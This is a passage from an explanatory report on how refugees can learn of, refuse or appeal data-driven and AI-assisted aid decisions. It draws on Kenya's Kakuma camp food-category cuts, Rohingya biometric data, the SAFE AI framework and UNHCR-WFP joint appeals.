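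The system's past judgements can also affect families after the agency closes it. Suppose the software marked a family as "low priority" in January, the agency closed the system in June, and staff copied the old register into a new programme in September. The label could still push the family down the list, although no caseworker has ever assessed them. Before closing the system, staff should delete such labels from the working register or mark them as expired, and keep a protected copy in case a family later challenges the decision.

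## What can the people affected know, refuse or contest?

Even a caseworker with the time and authority to correct a mistake can do so only after learning of it. Joljol Yahya, a refugee who has lived in Kenya's Kakuma camp for more than a decade, objects to a new system there that sorts households by vulnerability. Yahya (2025) writes in *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* that the sorting affected him and that he finds it hard to file a complaint because he has no job or income. He is studying for a master's degree and could publish his objection in English, which many of his neighbours could not do.

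Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed. Good review inside an agency does not guarantee it. If a family cannot reach the reviewer, she can use her skill and authority only on the cases that the agency chooses to show her.

### Four categories in Kakuma

Until August 2025, everyone in Kakuma received the same food aid. Then WFP, short of money, divided residents into four categories. Category 1, the most vulnerable, received 40% of a full ration, worth $8 per person a month, and Category 2 received 20%, worth $4. Categories 3 and 4, about a third of the camp's 300,000 refugees, received nothing. These figures come from *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, an allAfrica article by the researchers Madison Bakewell, Vittorio Bruni and Olivier Sterck. Single mothers were supposed to be in Category 1, but Louise, an unemployed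 single mother with young children, told the researchers she was in Category 3.

UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Kenya* (2026) calls the sorting "data-driven and evidence-based". The sorting relied on household records in the Enhanced Social Registry, a government database. UNHCR does not describe it as AI, so Kakuma is evidence about contesting a decision based on data. A decision based on a machine-learning model would probably be harder to contest. UNHCR reports that it had no socio-economic surveys of individual refugees, and that a 2024 study found that 85% of refugee households in Kakuma were in severe poverty by several measures. The categories therefore had to separate poor people from slightly less poor people using limited data.

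### Three rights and a public card

*A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) presents the voluntary SAFE AI framework, which sets out three rights for anyone whose life an AI-influenced decision shapes. Louise would have a right to know that automation had played a part in her case, to understand how (for example, that the registry listed an adult son with a job), and to contest the result, perhaps by showing that the son had left two years ago. Communities hold these rights too, so people in one camp should be able to find out whether two agencies there hold their systems to the same standard. A refugee could not enforce these rights in court, unlike those in EU law.

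The framework's Transparency Card mainly serves the right to know. An agency should publish a summary of the card before launch, so that people can object before the system affects them. It should also explain to communities, in local languages and through channels they already use rather than only on a web page, what the system does, who is accountable and how to challenge a decision. It should inform even people who never use the system and don't know it exists.

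But the card describes the system, and Louise wants to know about her own case. The card might accurately report that the system puts one household in ten in the wrong category. That would give her grounds for suspicion, but she still wouldn't know whether hers was one of them. To exercise the other two rights, she also needs an individual notice that states which facts put her in Category 3.

### What would a community decide?

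Helen McElhinney, who directs CDAC Network, thinks keeping a human in the loop does not go far enough, because that human could be a technical adviser at headquarters. In *Community-in-the-loop*, she calls for people affected by a crisis to take part in designing, using and overseeing the systems that influence their lives.

Under the guidance that accompanies SAFE AI, the people affected would help define the problem before an agency had chosen AI, and could reject AI altogether. During design, they would agree with the agency on what the system must never do and which data it may use. They would then test the system in their own languages, and once it was running they could require the agency to pause or stop it. In Kakuma, refugees with these powers might have insisted that nobody lose all their food before a home visit.

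The agency still decides how much power to share. McElhinney and colleagues ask it to define "how much control communities have" and to be open about which decisions it cannot hand over. They call consultation without real authority "participation washing". But an agency could follow much of their guidance while keeping control of the budget and the choice of supplier. They acknowledge that genuine co-design is very rare in the sector.

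Establishing who speaks for a camp is also hard. A committee of long-established residents may overlook families who arrived last month, and a majority could vote to put its own ethnic group first, which would violate impartiality. Eunice Ateyo of Friends of Lake Turkana, a local environmental group, asked for participation down to the smallest units of the camp, according to Daily Nation's *Facing tough choices, some refugees at Kakuma opt back home*. That would include more people, but Louise would still need someone to look at her record, because an agency can take a fair rule that the community approved and apply it wrongly to one household.

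CDAC Network tried out its approach in Kakuma too, working with the charity FilmAid Kenya in December 2024. CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* calls this the first documented effort to engage refugee communities in designing and governing AI. It was a pilot with no live system, and it depended on trust that FilmAid had built in the camp over years. One participant said that refugees need to be involved in decisions "because we refugees are the ones affected". The consultation also found that organisations had sometimes ignored what communities told them.

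The four categories took effect eight months later. Yahya writes that agencies consulted refugees only after designing the system. CDAC Network broke no promise, because it did not run the food programme, but the refugees who took part in its exercise gained no say over the decision that mattered most to them that year.

### When refusing costs a meal

In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* (2026), Patrick Vinck and Phuong Pham of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative doubt that asking for consent protects people who cannot help to design a system. They observe that people in crises often give information because they cannot register or receive a service without it, the same pressure that makes consent a poor legal basis for automating aid. They add that people cannot foresee later uses of the information, such as commercial processing or linkage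 with other datasets.

Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh have experienced both problems. Nearly a million of them in Cox's Bazar depend on digital systems for aid and essential services, according to *Rethinking digital humanitarianism* (Aziz, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *Rethinking Digital Humanitarianism in Rohingya Refugee Camps* recounts that some saw a new "smart card" with fingerprints, photographs and iris scans as coercive, because it would stop them passing as Bangladeshis and living outside the camps. In 2021 Human Rights Watch accused UNHCR of serious failures in handling such data. The allegation, as summarised by the Danish research institute DIIS, was that Bangladesh's government seemed to have obtained the data from UNHCR and passed it to Myanmar, the country the refugees had fled. UNHCR denied wrongdoing and said that refugees had consented, but consent is a weak defence if they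 believed they needed the card to get food.

Consent given under pressure can still be valid, as when a patient agrees to surgery they would die without. But illness, not the surgeon, has removed the patient's alternatives, and the surgery is itself the help. An agency can hand out flour without a predictive model, so if a family must accept one to get food, the agency has created that condition itself. The agency does need some information, such as the size of the family to calculate a ration, and explaining that would be more honest than asking for a signature.

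### Testing an opt-out

SAFE AI's principle of informed consent goes beyond data and would let people decide whether they want AI involved at all in decisions about their well-being. The ICRC's AI policy also has an opt-out clause. Opting out is useful only if people have a real alternative to the AI-assisted decision.

If 500 households in the district with 10,000 households and money for 2,900 asked for a person to assess them instead of the software, the assessments would take 167 hours at 20 minutes each, which is manageable. But if the agency first pays the 2,900 households at the top of the software's list, no money is left for those who refused. It could reserve 145 payments for them, so that 29% of each group is paid. If the 500 are needier than average, 145 is too few, and the agency is no longer giving aid by need alone. To set the number fairly, it would have to visit a sample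 of both groups and compare their need on the same measure.

For households to be free to refuse the software, one that opts out should therefore get the same amount of aid and the same chance of selection as an equally needy household that accepts it. It should not have to wait longer or travel further, and its file should carry no mark for having refused. Few agencies could offer this to everyone. If 6,000 households opted out, staff would need 2,000 hours to review their cases, or four weeks' work for 17 people. An agency that cannot provide that much staff time should not tell households that they can opt out.

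Opting out works better for services that people use individually. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can ask for a human moderator without taking anyone else's place on a list, though they and other users may wait longer for a reply.

Because consent is so weak in these conditions, Vinck and Pham argue that an agency should not use AI outputs to determine access to aid unless affected people have a meaningful way to appeal and staff have clear authority to reverse the result. The Transparency Card is more lenient. It includes a question about whether people lack accessible ways to challenge decisions, but for a project in the lowest risk tier, a "yes" leads to a fuller assessment and does not automatically halt the project.

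### One appeal, step by step

In the earlier example, the software removed a mother's household from a food register because she missed two distributions, one when fighting closed the road and one when her son was in hospital. Suppose she also has no phone, cannot read and speaks a language that few of the agency's staff know. UNHCR and WFP have run joint appeals in several countries, and their *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* (2024) describes how they think an appeal should work.

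She first needs notice. The two agencies recommend telling households their category at least three to six months before their aid changes. A text message or leaflet would not reach this mother, so someone has to tell her in person, in her language, or she will find out when she is turned away at the distribution point. In Kakuma, WFP planned to tell refugees in July 2025 what their categories were and how to seek recourse, and the cuts began in August. Kenya's government and WFP had introduced the general plan in January, according to Daily Nation's *Refugees in Kakuma document hunger, survival as aid cuts bite*, but a family could know about the plan without knowing its own category.

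People also need reasons they can contest, such as "you missed March and April" rather than "your score was 0.41". UNHCR and WFP favour publishing the criteria so that households can check whether they meet them. That works for a short list read aloud at a meeting, but not for a model like Togo's, which uses a thousand measures of phone use. Publishing the criteria also makes it easier to cheat, for instance by hiding a goat, but if an agency keeps them secret, people making honest appeals have to guess what to contest.

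She then needs somewhere to take her complaint. In Uganda, Rwanda, Niger and Mauritania, people appealed through help desks much more often than through helplines. A desk can help her if it has an interpreter and is close enough to reach with three children. Speech software might one day do the interpreting, but automated benchmarks leave out a lot, as Kemp, Castillejo and colleagues show for Rohingya in *How human input can help NLP research meet real-world needs in emergencies*. Only people who know the language can judge whether a system handles the right variety, works for women as well as men and is good enough for real communication. If the software mishears "the road was closed", the reviewer will assess an explanation the mother didn't give.

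Kapila describes two Rohingya refugees, Razia and Azmat. When Razia was wrongly struck from a food register, a chatbot investigated and passed the problem to a human decision-maker, and she was reinstated within a day. Azmat, an elderly man who could not update his biometric data, lost his aid and found no human to appeal to. Kapila gives no source for either story, so they are only illustrations, but they suggest that a chatbot can help people reach a human decision-maker as well as prevent them from doing so.

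The reviewer needs the authority to change the result. Vinck and Pham add that the reviewer also needs records of what went into the system and what came out. Here that means the attendance log and the dates when the road was closed. The agency that cuts the ration may not control the record used to justify the cut. In Kakuma, a government body led the registration, with help from UNHCR, WFP and the International Labour Organization. A refugee could persuade a WFP officer that the registry was wrong and still have to start again at another office.

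UNHCR and WFP think she should get an answer within one month if possible, and two at most. For a family that collects food monthly, two months can mean two more missed rations. Both agencies must also approve the change before she returns to the list. In Uganda, most people preferred to get the answer by phone. That doesn't work for her, so the desk has to give her a date to come back.

Whether the mother keeps receiving flour while she waits for an answer depends on when she appealed. UNHCR and WFP want staff to settle appeals before any aid changes, and to consider postponing the cut for households still waiting. This would have kept her flour coming if somebody had told her about the cut early enough for her to appeal before it took effect.

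### When the rule itself is wrong

The mother has a good case because the agency misread a fact. An old man who lives alone may have no case if the programme pays only families with children. UNHCR and WFP call this a "design exclusion error", meaning that he is in need but does not meet the criteria. Joint appeals usually correct registration data, which would not help him.

The two agencies suggest that staff could reassess such households through home visits, but knew of no joint appeals process that had tried it. They advise against inviting people to request these visits, because too many would. Instead, field staff and community representatives would identify the households and appeal on their behalf. This keeps the workload down, but the old man depends on one of them noticing him, and the agencies warn that representatives sometimes overlook marginalised people. If many appeals fail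 for the same reason, the agency should change the criteria.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

The brief gives appeal rates for three countries. The rates are for households that the agencies had not placed in the most vulnerable category, some of which were already getting a smaller amount of aid.

| Country and year | Households that appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Households that moved to a higher category |
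|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 2021 | 16% after six months | 71% | 11% |
| Uganda, 2022 | 23% after four months | no data | no data |
| Mauritania, 2022 | 41% | 60% | 25% |

In both countries with results, most appeals succeeded, so many households had been in the wrong category, at least by the time a reviewer looked at their cases. The figures can't show how many other households had a good case but never appealed.

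Appeals also take reviewers and money. In the district of 10,000 households, the agency turns down 7,100. At Rwanda's rates, about 1,140 of them would appeal and 810 would win. At Mauritania's, about 2,900 would appeal and 1,750 would win. An agency that had planned for 450 complaints and set aside money for 150 payments would soon run out of both reviewers and money. UNHCR and WFP recommend a reserve for successful appeals. If it runs out, they suggest raising more funds, adjusting the size of everyone's aid, or putting successful households on a waiting list, which would leave those households still without aid after winning their appeals.

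To cope with the number of appeals, UNHCR ran a project with WFP from January 2024 to sort them automatically for follow-up. The brief suggests starting with appeals that are likely to succeed, based on the household's existing record and the explanation it gives when it appeals. This gets help to people with clear cases sooner. But a household whose record is wrong, and whose explanation a clerk wrote down badly, could end up at the back of the queue because of the error it is trying to correct.

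It is unclear how many people in Kakuma appealed or how many won. In August 2025 Jemo Emot, a South Sudanese refugee who documented life in the camp on TikTok, told Daily Nation that many people were in the wrong category and that nobody had made any corrections. Yahya writes that proper channels for complaints exist, but also that refugees have no accessible or timely way to appeal, which could both be true if people cannot use the channels.

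### Do people want a human to decide?

Researchers have seldom asked people in crises whether they would rather have a person or a computer decide about their aid. The closest evidence is the fairness ratings from the Bangladesh pilot, but the residents who gave them knew almost nothing about the phone model.

In Kakuma, Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck found that none of the refugees they spoke with, in any category, supported the new system. Their article does not give the number of interviews, and the refugees were judging the categories, not automation. Amina, a 41-year-old single mother of two, told them, "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful." She was rejecting the ranking itself, and a survey that offered only a choice between human and machine ranking would not have recorded her objection.

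Equal shares would have meant less aid for the people most in need. About two-thirds of residents were receiving either $4 or $8 a month. Dividing the same money among everyone would have given each person between $2.70 and $5.30, so a disabled person with no income would have lost at least a third of her aid. The researchers answer that nearly everyone in Kakuma is poor and that families with a little more are expected to share it, so giving food to someone who could manage without it wastes little, while cutting off the wrong family can be fatal. This argument is persuasive for Kakuma, but less so for a place where half the households can feed themselves.

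In October 2025 WFP began giving Category 3 households a $4 cash transfer. UNHCR attributes the improvement in rations that month to new funding, so it isn't clear that protests or appeals caused it. Louise's category would have received some help again whether or not anyone reviewed her file.
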